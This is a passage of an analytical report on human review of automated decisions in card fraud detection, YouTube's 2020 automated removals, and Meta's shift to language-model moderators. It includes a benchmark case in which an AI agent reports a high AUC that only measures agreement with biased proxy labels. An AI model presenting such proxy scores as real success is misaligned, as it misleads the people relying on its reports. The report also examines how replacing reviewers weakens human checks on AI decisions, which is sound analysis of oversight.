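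| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers, averaged | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
| Feedback only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Correct labels for every payment of the last week | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Feedback and late labels pooled | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

With the same labels and the same number of phone calls, separate training finds 37 compromised cards a day and pooling finds 25. Separate training also beats the classifier in the middle row, which uses fresh labels that no real bank could have. That classifier has the highest AUC because it ranks *all* payments best, but investigators see only the top of the list, where it does worse than feedback alone. A bank that chose its classifier by AUC would therefore have picked one that finds fewer compromised cards than separate training does.

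Precision also depends on the base rate. It peaked in February 2015, the month with the most compromised cards, and was low in October 2014, when there were fewest.

Larger teams find more fraud, with diminishing returns. On the 2013–14 data, normalised card precision rose from 40% with 100 checks a day to 48% with 300. If those averages held on a day with 150 compromised cards, investigators would find 40 of them with 100 checks and 72 with 300.

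### What reviewed cases can't teach

Feedback improves the top of the list, but the sample it comes from does not represent payments as a whole. More than a third of the cards that investigators checked were compromised, while only about 0.2% of all payments were fraudulent. The sample also leaves out payments the classifier already rates as safe. If thieves start making €5 payments that get low scores, no investigator checks them, so the feedback contains no examples of the new fraud and the retrained classifier still gives it low scores.

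This is the selective-labels problem, which arises when a decision about a case determines whether anyone learns the right answer. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from medical testing, lending, financial auditing and content moderation. Card fraud is a fairly mild case, because customers report some of the frauds that investigators never saw. But if a customer overlooks a fraudulent €5 payment, the bank eventually records it as genuine, and the classifier trains on a wrong label.

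*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) points out that when a system blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent. A blocking rule that mostly stops honest customers can therefore look successful for a long time.

The standard statistical correction is to give more weight to the kinds of cases that rarely get reviewed. A payment with a 1% chance of review would count 50 times as much as one with a 50% chance. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried this on the feedback classifier, and its card precision fell from 32% to 26%. They think this happened because payments more likely to be fraud are also more likely to be reviewed, so the correction gives less weight to the examples that matter most. Weighting also can't help with kinds of payment that have no chance of review.

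AI agents can run into the same problem. *Argo-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark with simulated company data. In one task, an agent has to work out which of 308 delivery couriers are stealing orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained models on the past decisions of the company's risk engine and reached an AUC of 0.932. That figure measures agreement with the engine and its fraud desk, whose history the benchmark describes as reliable in only one direction. Astra's notes called the labels proxies, but the prompt had recommended them, so the problem came partly from the prompt.

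### Reviewing some low-scoring cases

The remedy is to review some cases that don't look suspicious. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) studied this for insurance claims in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. In their simulation, each claim has two characteristics between 0 and 1, and both raise the chance of fraud with a true weight of 1. An insurer that always investigates the most suspicious claim keeps choosing claims where both characteristics are at their maximum. From those claims, it can learn that the weights add up to 2, but it can't distinguish the true weights from, for example, 1.5 and 0.5. With those wrong weights, it would estimate the chance of fraud at 82% for a claim with only the first characteristic and 62% for a claim with only the second, when both should be 73%.

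After 1,000 investigations, the estimates had settled on wrong values. Revelas and colleagues then chose claims at random, with each claim's probability proportional to its score, and the estimates settled on the right values. They have not proved that this always works.

When fraud is rare, choosing payments in proportion to their scores finds far fewer frauds than reviewing the highest-scoring ones. In the earlier example with a million payments, the 10,000 highest-scoring payments contain 1,200 frauds and the other 990,000 contain 800. If scores match the true chance of fraud, about 40% of the reviews would go to the large, mostly genuine group. If we treat the scores within each group as equal, investigators would find roughly 720 frauds a day instead of 1,200.

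A bank could instead set aside 500 of its 10,000 reviews for a random audit of the payments that nobody would otherwise check. The team would then miss at most about 60 frauds a day that it now catches, and probably fewer, since the bank would drop the least suspicious alerts. The audit would find about 12 frauds a month, give or take seven. That is enough to estimate that the team misses between 300 and 1,300 frauds a day, but far too few examples to train a classifier well on new kinds of fraud. Concentrating these reviews on payments with middling scores would supply more examples.

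Investigators may not cooperate either. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say investigators would ignore requests to check payments chosen only because the answers would be informative, since each such check leaves a riskier payment unchecked. A bank that wants these checks probably has to set aside staff or a quota for them.

### Seasons and fraudsters

People buy more before the holidays, and they buy different things, so a fixed team reviews a smaller share of payments in December and a larger share in January. Unusual gift purchases may also raise the fraud scores of honest customers. Because the pattern repeats each year, a bank can prepare for it with last year's data. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) measured how Belgian card payments shifted between March and May 2015, grouped the data by similarity, and used the groups in fraud detection.

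Fraudsters change their methods in response to the checks. If a bank blocks suspicious electronics purchases, thieves may switch to gift cards, and last year's data then describes a type of fraud that the bank has already made unprofitable. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes that fraudsters also have an incentive to make their payments look ordinary, which leaves little to detect until the payments are labeled as fraud.

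The delay before labels arrive varies by product. Card issuers set a deadline for disputes, which caps the delay. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a delay of 12 to 36 months for consumer lending, where the lender has to wait for the loan to run its course.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tested a classifier that was never updated. With labels arriving after 15 days, this frozen classifier found 20 compromised cards per 100 checks on the 2013–14 data. Retraining daily on the late labels raised this to 24, and adding the feedback classifier raised it to 38. On the 2014–15 data, the figures were 23, 24 and 38. Daily retraining on old labels therefore helped surprisingly little, and most of the gain came from the investigators' answers. These experiments don't separate the effects of seasonal changes from the effects of changes in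 fraudsters' behaviour. In another test, which joined months from different parts of the year to create sudden shifts, card precision fell by 7.7% for the combined method and 12.5% for late labels alone.

### Deciding who reviews what

So far, investigators have simply taken the highest scores. That isn't always the best use of their time, because a person may be no better than the classifier at some of the hardest cases. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, work out the best assignment when each person or model must handle a fixed fraction of cases. Each case goes to whoever has the highest value of

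expected accuracy on this case − price of that reviewer's time

where the prices are set so that everyone ends up with the right fraction. With one person and one model, the person gets the cases where their *advantage* over the model is largest. Suppose the model is 60% accurate on one case and the person 65%, while on another the model is 80% accurate and the person 99%. The person should take the second, even though the model is less reliable on the first.

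The method also differs from an alert budget because it fixes the fraction of cases sent to people rather than the number. If people must handle 10% of cases and traffic triples, the method still sends them 10%, so the company has to triple its staff or let a queue build up.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the queue in the decision. A language model answers questions and can pass any of them to human experts, who are always right in this setup. The best policy passes on a question when

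chance that the model is right < 1 − (cost of one more review) / (cost of a wrong answer)

Reviewing one case delays every case behind it, so a review causes a greater loss when the queue is long. If a wrong answer is a loss of 10 and a review with an empty queue is a loss of 1, the model should send a question to a person when it is less than 90% likely to be right. If a long queue raises the loss from a review to 4, the threshold drops to 60%. A question the model is 80% likely to get right would then go to a person on a quiet morning, but the model would answer it on a busy afternoon. This is sensible for the operator, but it means that a policy of sending uncertain cases to an expert covers different cases at different times of day.

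The method must also learn how reliable the model is, and it can learn this only from the questions that experts review. If the model gets lucky early on with one kind of question, the system may stop sending that kind to experts and never discover that it overestimated the model. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower bound in place of the observed accuracy. With 50,000 rounds planned, the bound is about 2% for a model that was right on 4 of 5 reviewed questions, and about 56% for one that was right on 80 of 100. Reviews are therefore frequent at first and become rarer as evidence builds up, so the share of questions that people review can fall after release because the method is working as intended.

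Adjusting to the queue doesn't always improve results. Zeimarani and colleagues compared a fixed rule, which blocks the most suspicious transfers outright and sends others to analysts, with a rule that flags fewer transfers as the queue grows. The fixed rule did better with a full team of six, but its advantage disappeared when they halved the team, so a bank that chooses its rule while fully staffed may have the wrong one after layoffs.

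Investigators also differ in which cases they get right. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, used one model to estimate the chance of fraud and another to predict which analyst would get a case right. A solver then assigned the cases within each person's workload limit. In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, this reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The solver receives the limits when it assigns cases, so the system can adapt when someone is on holiday.

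Alves and colleagues, who work at the fraud detection company Feedzai, also warn against a popular design that trains the classifier and the assignment rule together. The classifier then specialises in the cases it is likely to keep and gets worse at those likely to go to people. If people become unavailable, the classifier has to decide the cases it is worst at, so a fall in the reviewed share does more damage than its size alone would suggest.

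Some researchers want language models to investigate card fraud. *FAA Framework* (2025) tries to automate most of an investigation, including the documentation of evidence. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) finds limited evidence so far on whether such an agent makes better decisions than the classifier it relies on. It also examines using disagreements between the agent and the classifier to decide when a person must review a case. The number of human reviews would then depend on how often the two disagree, which could change with an update to either one.

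## YouTube's switch to automated removal in 2020

When COVID-19 emptied its offices in March 2020, YouTube ran short of reviewers and let its software remove many videos without anyone checking them. A card fraud team that runs out of time, by contrast, lets the remaining payments through. In the next full quarter, YouTube's removals nearly doubled, and so did the fraction of appeals that succeeded.

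### From flag to removal

YouTube's software scans each video as soon as someone tries to publish it. YouTube says in its published answers about enforcement that the software usually passes a suspicious video to a trained reviewer, who decides whether it breaks the rules. Reviewers also decide on videos that users report. The software removes a video on its own only when its judgment is very likely to be right, mainly for spam and copies of videos that reviewers have already rejected.

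The reviewers are the trusted handler here, and they often overrule the software. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), they clear "millions" of flagged videos each quarter. YouTube was removing about 6 million videos a quarter before the pandemic, so if "millions" means at least 2 million, reviewers were rejecting at least 25% of the software's flags.

When YouTube removes a video, it can also penalize the creator's channel. After a first warning, each violation normally brings a strike. The first strike stops the creator from posting for a week, and the second for two weeks. After a third strike within 90 days, YouTube terminates the channel.

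### The decision to remove without review

YouTube had about 10,000 reviewers. Scott and Kayali of Politico report in *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (2020) that the big platforms at first ruled out reviewing from home because of concerns about people's data. On March 16, 2020, YouTube announced that its software would start removing some videos without human review. It warned creators that the software would make mistakes and that appeals would take longer.

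In its August post, YouTube said it had considered two options. It could rely less on the software and remove only what the remaining reviewers could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let the software "cast a wider net" and accept that some videos that didn't violate its policies would also be removed. It chose the second option, and accepted even lower accuracy when removing videos in the categories of child safety and violent extremism.

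In the table below, the counts for both quarters of 2020 come from *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (Tubefilter, 2020). The 2019 figures come from an earlier report by the same news site (Tubefilter, 2020).

| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals appealed | 109,000 | 166,000 | 325,000 |
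| Videos reinstated | 24,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as share of removals | 1.8% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Success rate of appeals | 22% | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstated as share of removals | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

(In June 2020, YouTube changed how it counts appeals and corrected its late-2019 data on reinstatements, so the first column may not be fully comparable.)

YouTube's post says that removals "more than" doubled, but by these counts they rose by a factor of 1.9. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million removals for the first quarter. That figure would make YouTube's wording correct, but it conflicts with Tubefilter's.

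Much of the increase came from the two areas where YouTube had accepted lower accuracy. Removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000, according to TheWrap. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that child safety became the most common reason for removal, with 3.8 million videos. YouTube says removals in these areas more than tripled, whereas TheWrap says child-safety removals doubled. Either way, the two areas account for at least about half of the 5.3 million extra removals. The child-safety removals included dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

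Axios also reports that software was the first to detect 95% of the removed videos, though a person may still have decided to remove them. YouTube's enforcement report covers flags, removals and appeals, but not uploads or the number of videos that people reviewed. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the share of uploads that people screened, even for the quarter in which YouTube deliberately reduced that share.

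### What the appeals can show

Creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and 50% of those appeals succeeded. If the reviewers who handled the appeals were always right, about 161,000 of the appealed removals were wrongful, or 1.4% of all removals. Any number of the other 11 million removals, which nobody appealed, could also have been mistakes. Applying the 50% rate to all removals would give about 5.7 million wrongful ones, but the creators who appealed were probably more likely than others to have a good case.

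Working out the error rate requires one more number:

reinstated share of removals = error rate × chance that the owner of a wrongly removed video appeals

Nobody outside YouTube knows the second factor on the right. The table shows what the error rate would be for three guesses.

| Chance that a wronged owner appeals | Error rate, Jan–Mar | Error rate, Apr–Jun | Wrongful removals, Apr–Jun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
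| 50% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.3 million |
| 10% | 6.7% | 14% | 1.6 million |
| 3% | 22% | 47% | 5.4 million |

The error rate roughly doubles in every row because each row uses the same chance of an appeal for both quarters. But that chance probably fell, because owners had less reason to appeal. YouTube withheld strikes for unreviewed removals unless it had very high confidence that the video broke the rules, so most owners of these videos lost a video but could keep posting. They also knew that an appeal would be slow. If the chance of an appeal fell from 10% to 5%, the error rate would have risen from 6.7% to 28%.

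The error rate almost certainly rose, though the appeals don't show how high it was in either quarter. YouTube says it accepted lower accuracy. It had also told creators to expect mistakes and invited them to appeal, which may have made appeals more likely. But for the error rate to have stayed the same, owners of wrongly removed videos would have had to become twice as likely to appeal, at a time when most of them had less to lose.

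According to MyJoyOnline, about three quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, so many owners may not have cared enough to appeal.

The success rate is a worse guide to accuracy than the reinstated share, because it also depends on how many people appeal correct removals. Strikes give rule-breakers a reason to appeal. When YouTube withheld strikes, fewer of them probably did, which would raise the success rate even if the software were as accurate as before.

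In a different quarter covered by Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube removed 9.46 million videos, received 482,453 appeals and reinstated 72,301 videos. It reinstated 0.8% of the videos it removed, slightly more than the 0.7% of early 2020. The success rate of appeals looks much better, at 15% compared with 25% in early 2020, because owners appealed about twice as often and most of the additional appeals failed.

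The comparison is also less precise because creators have 30 days to appeal. Some appeals against removals in late March therefore count toward the next quarter, and reinstatements can come even later.

A random audit of removed videos would have avoided these problems, because it doesn't depend on who complains. Checking 1,000 of the 11.4 million videos would have given the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. That is a small job even for a depleted team, but YouTube's enforcement report doesn't include such an error rate.

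### The harmful videos that people still watched

Appeals reveal nothing about harmful videos that stayed up, since nobody appeals against being left alone. For these, YouTube has a random audit of a different kind. It draws a sample of views, has reviewers judge the videos, and estimates the percentage of all views that went to videos that break its rules. It calls this the violative view rate. Google gives these ranges, which have 95% confidence:

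| Quarter | Share of views on rule-breaking videos |
| --- | --- |
| Oct–Dec 2019 | 0.16–0.18% |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 0.17–0.20% |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 0.18–0.21% |
| Jul–Sep 2020 | 0.15–0.17% |

The rate did not fall when removals nearly doubled. The extra removals may still have helped, because people may have uploaded more harmful videos during lockdown, and without the software the rate might have risen. The rate is also based on views, so removing a video that almost nobody would have watched hardly changes it, whether or not the removal was right.

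The audit leaves out spam and livestreams, and its confidence ranges don't include errors by the reviewers. In the last two weeks of March and the first two of April, YouTube didn't have enough reviewers to judge the whole sample, so the data may be unrepresentative for the weeks of the switch. YouTube first published the rate in April 2021, too late to help anyone judge the decision at the time. Reuters' *YouTube discloses prevalence of rule-breaking videos for first time* reports that YouTube would not commit to an external audit.

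### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook also sent its reviewers home in March 2020. The table shows that the number of pieces of content it acted on rose in some cases and fell in others. The first two columns are from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), and the last is from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

| | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
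| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 809,000 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

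In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020), Guy Rosen, the Facebook vice president responsible for enforcement, attributed the falls to having fewer reviewers. Facebook relies heavily on people to review posts about self-harm and child exploitation, and their decisions also help its software find identical and near-identical copies. One fewer decision by a reviewer can therefore mean many fewer automatic removals, which may partly explain why action on self-harm fell by as much as 79% on Instagram. For hate speech, Facebook had extended its automation to more languages, and the number of actions more than doubled.

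Facebook more than doubled its action on hate speech, so Tubefilter oversimplifies when it says the company took the opposite approach to YouTube and erred on the side of removing less. The falls it cites, of almost half for child sexual abuse and 79% for suicide-related content, match Instagram's figures, while action on child exploitation rose on Facebook itself.

The rebound on Instagram over the summer fits Rosen's explanation, although reviewers were returning while the software was improving. The evidence is weaker for self-harm on Facebook, where the count fell from 1.7 million to 911,000. It had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million in the next quarter, and reviewers were at work for most of that quarter.

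Appeals were an even worse measure of mistakes at Facebook than at YouTube, because Facebook often had nobody to review them. Successful appeals fell from 2.3 million to 12,600, according to Scott and Kayali. But Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reports that Facebook restored 533,000 posts it had removed under its terrorism rules and 135,000 under its rules on organised hate, all without an appeal. Facebook also stopped estimating how many views went to violent content and adult nudity that quarter, because it had prioritised removing harmful content over measuring it.

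### Acting unchecked or not acting

A company with more flagged items than its reviewers can check must either act on the rest unchecked or leave them alone. If p is the chance that a flagged item really breaks the rules, acting unchecked does less harm when

p × harm of leaving a bad item up > (1 − p) × harm of removing a good one

If wrongly removing a video is as harmful as wrongly leaving one up, YouTube should remove any video that is more than 50% likely to break its rules. If leaving up a video that endangers a child is nine times as harmful as removing an innocent one, the threshold falls to 10%, even though as many as nine in ten removals could then be wrong. YouTube's choice to accept more mistaken removals in child safety is easy to defend on these grounds.

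Violent extremism is a harder case because wrongful removals can also do serious harm. Scott and Kayali report that platforms closed the accounts of scores of Syrian activists, often with no right to appeal, in a country where campaigners use social media to document possible war crimes.

Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, argues that moderation at this scale always involves choosing which errors to prefer, and that the pandemic only made the choice more visible. But accepting more wrongful removals doesn't guarantee that a check will catch most of the harm. In her example of Facebook's ban on advertisements for medical masks, the software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals while scammers' advertisements kept running.

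YouTube could also limit a video's audience without deleting it, and said in March that it might keep some unreviewed content out of search results and recommendations. Withholding strikes made each wrongful removal less harmful, and so made removal without human review easier to justify.

### Reviewers return

In September 2020, Alex Barker and Hannah Murphy reported in the *Financial Times* that YouTube was going back to using more human reviewers. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told them the software was good at finding potentially harmful videos but often not so good at deciding which ones to remove. He said people made more nuanced decisions, especially about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation.

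The share of views on rule-breaking videos was lower that quarter than in the spring, but returning reviewers may not be the reason. When Tubefilter published *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) on September 21, it was still asking YouTube how many reviewers were back.

YouTube presented automated removal as a temporary measure, unlike Meta's later replacement of reviewers with language models, but YouTube's measure outlasted the first lockdowns. On April 23, 2021, more than a year after the switch, YouTube (2021) announced that it would "continue to rely more on technology" because infections were rising again in some parts of the world.

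## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models

YouTube presented its removals without human review as a temporary measure. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is deliberately replacing reviewers and argues that language models now make better decisions than people. If that is true, moderation could improve as humans make a smaller share of the decisions. But Meta also relies on human reviewers to check its software's decisions, so replacing them could weaken the evidence that the models do better.

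### More human review in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would limit automated enforcement mostly to severe violations, to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. The effects on Facebook in the EU are partly visible because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes large platforms publish moderation figures. The table's figures for April to September 2024 come from a DSA report by Meta (2024), and those for January to June 2025 come from Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

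| Reason for removal | Automated, 2024 | Automated, 2025 | Not automated, 2024 | Not automated, 2025 | Restored, 2024 | Restored, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bullying and harassment | 56% | 15% | 407,000 | 1,156,000 | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Violence and incitement | 75% | 11% | 140,000 | 607,000 | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Hate speech | 82% | 49% | 202,000 | 470,000 | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 95% | 94% | 121,000 | 185,000 | 3.5% | 7.6% |
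| Spam | 98% | 99% | 131,000 | 62,000 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| All removals | 95% | 81% | 2.6 million | 4.5 million | 1.8% | 3.3% |

("Restored" is the number of posts that Meta put back after an appeal, as a share of removals. Some of those appeals concern earlier removals. Meta also renamed some categories between the reports, and hate speech became "hateful conduct".)

Facebook's software largely stopped removing bullying and threats on its own. People, presumably acting on users' reports, removed almost three times as many bullying posts as before and over four times as many posts for violence and incitement. The first big change of this period therefore raised the share of removals decided by people.

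The restored share fell by about a fifth in the three categories where people took over much of the work, but doubled for nudity, which software still handled. This seems to favour human review, though restorations depend on who appeals, as they did at YouTube.

The bottom row is harder to interpret because 72% of removals in the 2024 report fell under no named policy, compared with 1% in the 2025 report. Nearly all of the unnamed removals in the 2024 report were automated. Leaving them out cuts the automated share for 2024 from 95% to 90%, so part of the fall to 81% may come from Meta no longer removing some kinds of content, which the report doesn't identify.

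Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (August 2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the US by more than 75%. Some of that reduction could come from removing less content. In the EU, Facebook's removals fell by half.

### The switch to language models

Meanwhile, Meta was testing language models as reviewers. In May 2025, it wrote that they were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas" (as reported by WYSU, 2025). That December, it said in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it would move to such models "over the next few years" and use less human review where the work was easy to automate.

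On March 19, 2026, Meta said in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that a model would take over only after it had consistently beaten the existing methods in all of the company's tests, which include comparisons with its most experienced reviewers. People would still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the most complex and consequential decisions, including the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account. In one early test, a model caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

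The same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon cut back on the outside companies that supply reviewers.

In June 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta aimed to automate at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places the first half of this change in 2025, but that is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement in December 2025 that the transition would take years. If most of it happened in 2026, Meta moved much faster than it had suggested.

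### Half of review requests

A review request is a case that would otherwise wait for a person's decision. Most of Meta's moderation decisions never involve a review request, because older software already makes them. Social Media Today (2026) missed this distinction when it concluded from the 90% target that AI would soon make nearly all decisions about posts and ads.

Facebook's EU removals give a rough idea of the difference. In early 2025, 81% were automated. If language models had taken over half of the remaining 19%, the automated share would have risen to about 91%, and if they had taken over 90% of it, the share would have risen to 98%. These are only illustrations, since the newspaper's figure also covers decisions other than removals and places outside the EU.

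The size of the decline also depends on the starting point. People removed 4.5 million posts in the EU in early 2025, up from 2.6 million in the half-year from April 2024. Halving the 2025 figure leaves 2.2 million, only 14% below the 2024 level. Someone who knew about the halving but not the earlier rise would think human review had shrunk far more.

Giving models half of the requests also does not necessarily halve the reviewers' work. Suppose the models take the easier half, which took reviewers 20 seconds per case, and people keep the half that takes a minute per case. The reviewers would still have three quarters of their original work. If a company laid off half of them, each remaining reviewer would have 50% more work, or the queue would grow.

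### What the employees say and what Meta's tests show

In November 2026, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the change had gone badly. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. The employees also said that the systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), one employee said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could fix a mistake.

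Meta replied that, in its latest tests, the new systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than people when they act against content that breaks its rules, and find 10% more actual violations. It added that users can appeal.

Both accounts could be accurate. The employees see failures firsthand but can't say how common they are, and human reviewers made mistakes too. Meta has counted mistakes, but on tests it designed. In its statement, Meta doesn't say how many mistakes human reviewers made, which languages it tested, or how it decided which answers were correct.

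The autumn's best-known failures don't answer the question either. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, and the next day cited its network security systems. Neither explanation involves a language model doing a reviewer's job. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting its posts before the election, and Meta blamed technical errors. Wallace reports that Meta told the electoral court that, among other measures, people would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. For those few accounts, Meta promised a screened share of 100%, with people as the trusted handler.

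Most users have no such guarantee. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that people who wrongly lose an account can often appeal only to more AI. Meta said in March that people make the final decision on such appeals, which is hard to reconcile with Constantin's report unless few appeals reach a final decision. Facebook users in the EU filed 3.8 million appeals against account terminations in the first half of 2025, about 21,000 a day. Meta's DSA report for that period gives the number that succeeded but not the number that a person decided.

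### What the average hides

A model can make 13% fewer mistakes on average and still be much worse for some users. Suppose that people get 10% of decisions wrong in every language. A model gets 8% wrong in the languages that make up 90% of cases, and 15% wrong in the rest:

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%

That is exactly 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers make overall, but 50% more for speakers of the smaller languages. The same could happen with types of content. A model that is excellent at spotting sexual solicitation but poor at recognising satire would do well on average if the test contained more solicitation than satire.

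Meta's DSA report for early 2025 contains a real example of this kind of misleading average. Meta restored 4.1% of everything that its software had acted on across Facebook and Instagram. But for ordinary Facebook posts, the restored share was higher in all 24 official EU languages, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English. The overall figure is probably so low because it includes automatic account terminations, which Meta rarely reversed and which outnumbered automatically removed posts on Facebook by more than five to one.

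These figures only partly support the employees' complaint about languages. Italian, Spanish and Dutch had rates above 20%, about twice the rate for English. But Estonian, Irish and Romanian had lower rates than English, even though Estonian had three reviewers and Spanish had 3,045. The figures also predate most of the switch to language models. A low rate may mean that the software makes few mistakes, or that few people appeal and few reviewers can recognise a mistake when someone does appeal.

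For each combination of language and content type, a useful breakdown would give the number of cases, the fraction of removals that were wrong and the fraction of violations missed, both for the model and for the reviewers it replaced. The fraction of violations missed has to come from a random audit.

A test large enough to support Meta's average would also be large enough to find serious problems in about eleven separate groups, if Meta spread the cases evenly among them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mistakes from 10% to 15% at the standard 5% significance level, Meta would need about 700 decisions by people and 700 by the model. Confirming a fall from 10% to 8.7% would take about 8,000 of each.

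### Fewer reviewers, fewer labels

When reviewers remove a post, they also mark which policy it broke, and Meta uses these labels to train its classifiers. Before launching a new tool, Meta runs it without letting it act, and people check what it would have done. After launch, Meta audits random samples of decisions by software and by reviewers. If the appeals or other figures for an AI tool look abnormal, Meta may send people a sample of the tool's recent decisions to label.

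Replacing reviewers with models cuts the first supply of labels automatically, because when a model decides a case, the only new label is its own. Training on those labels would mostly make the next model repeat the same mistakes. The other two supplies depend on how many people Meta keeps for testing.

Losing routine labels does limited harm to measurement, because reviewers mostly saw posts that users or software had already flagged. Their labels therefore had the same bias as card fraud investigators' labels. A random audit of a few thousand posts gives a better estimate of the error rate than millions of routine decisions. A language model can also apply a written policy directly, so it may need fewer examples than an older classifier.

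But small audits can miss new kinds of violations. If a drug dealer invents a code word that appears in one post in a million, an audit of 10,000 posts has about a 1% chance of including it. A large team reading users' reports all day would probably find it sooner. Audits also need people who understand the language. In mid-2025, Meta had three reviewers for Latvian and one for Maltese. If a team that small loses one person, there may be nobody left to check the model.

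Meta is also changing how it measures prevalence, its version of YouTube's violative view rate. Both metrics come from labelled samples. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, Meta said that it was starting to use AI to help with this measurement and that later reports would reflect the change.

The labellers can make a large difference to the result. According to the same publication, measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, with no known change in what people were posting. Meta attributed the increase to better training for reviewers and changes in how they work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes a similar case involving violent content on Facebook in 2024.

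Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. The models may well have caused this drop, but it is hard to interpret because Meta had just announced a change of labellers, and another recent change of labellers had moved a similar measure by even more.

Prevalence estimates are less reliable when similar models remove violations and label the sample. Suppose a model removes every violation it recognises, leaving only those it doesn't recognise on the platform. If the model labelling the sample misses the same violations, it will find none, and measured prevalence will be zero however many remain. Real systems won't be this extreme, but violations that both models miss will always make measured prevalence too low.

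The other evidence is more favourable to Meta. Measured prevalence of violent content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms in the first half of 2026, so the measurement can still show a worsening. Meta attributes the rise to world events. Precision, the fraction of removals that were correct, was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. By the end of June 2026 it averaged about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram. If models had taken over half of review requests and were much worse than people, precision should have fallen, unless Meta had begun judging removals more leniently. Meta's monitoring also caught a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

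Meta's figures show no damage yet from having fewer human labels, but they are a poor measure of it because they are global averages and precision doesn't count missed violations. Any damage should also take time to appear, as language and evasion tactics drift from the examples people labelled. Meta could ease the concern by publishing how many posts people label for its audits in each language and how often those people disagree with the models.

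### Following the share from outside

In principle, the DSA lets outsiders follow the change. Large platforms must publish regular reports with totals and send a "statement of reasons" to a public database each time they restrict a post or an account. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), every published statement records whether the decision was automated, and a separate flag covers automated detection.

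*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the two sources for the second half of 2025, the first period in which all platforms had to use the same report template. It analyses 630 million statements from eight platforms. The table gives the results for five of these platforms.

| Platform | Statements | Decisions in the database | Conflict with the platform's own report |
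| --- | --- | --- | --- |
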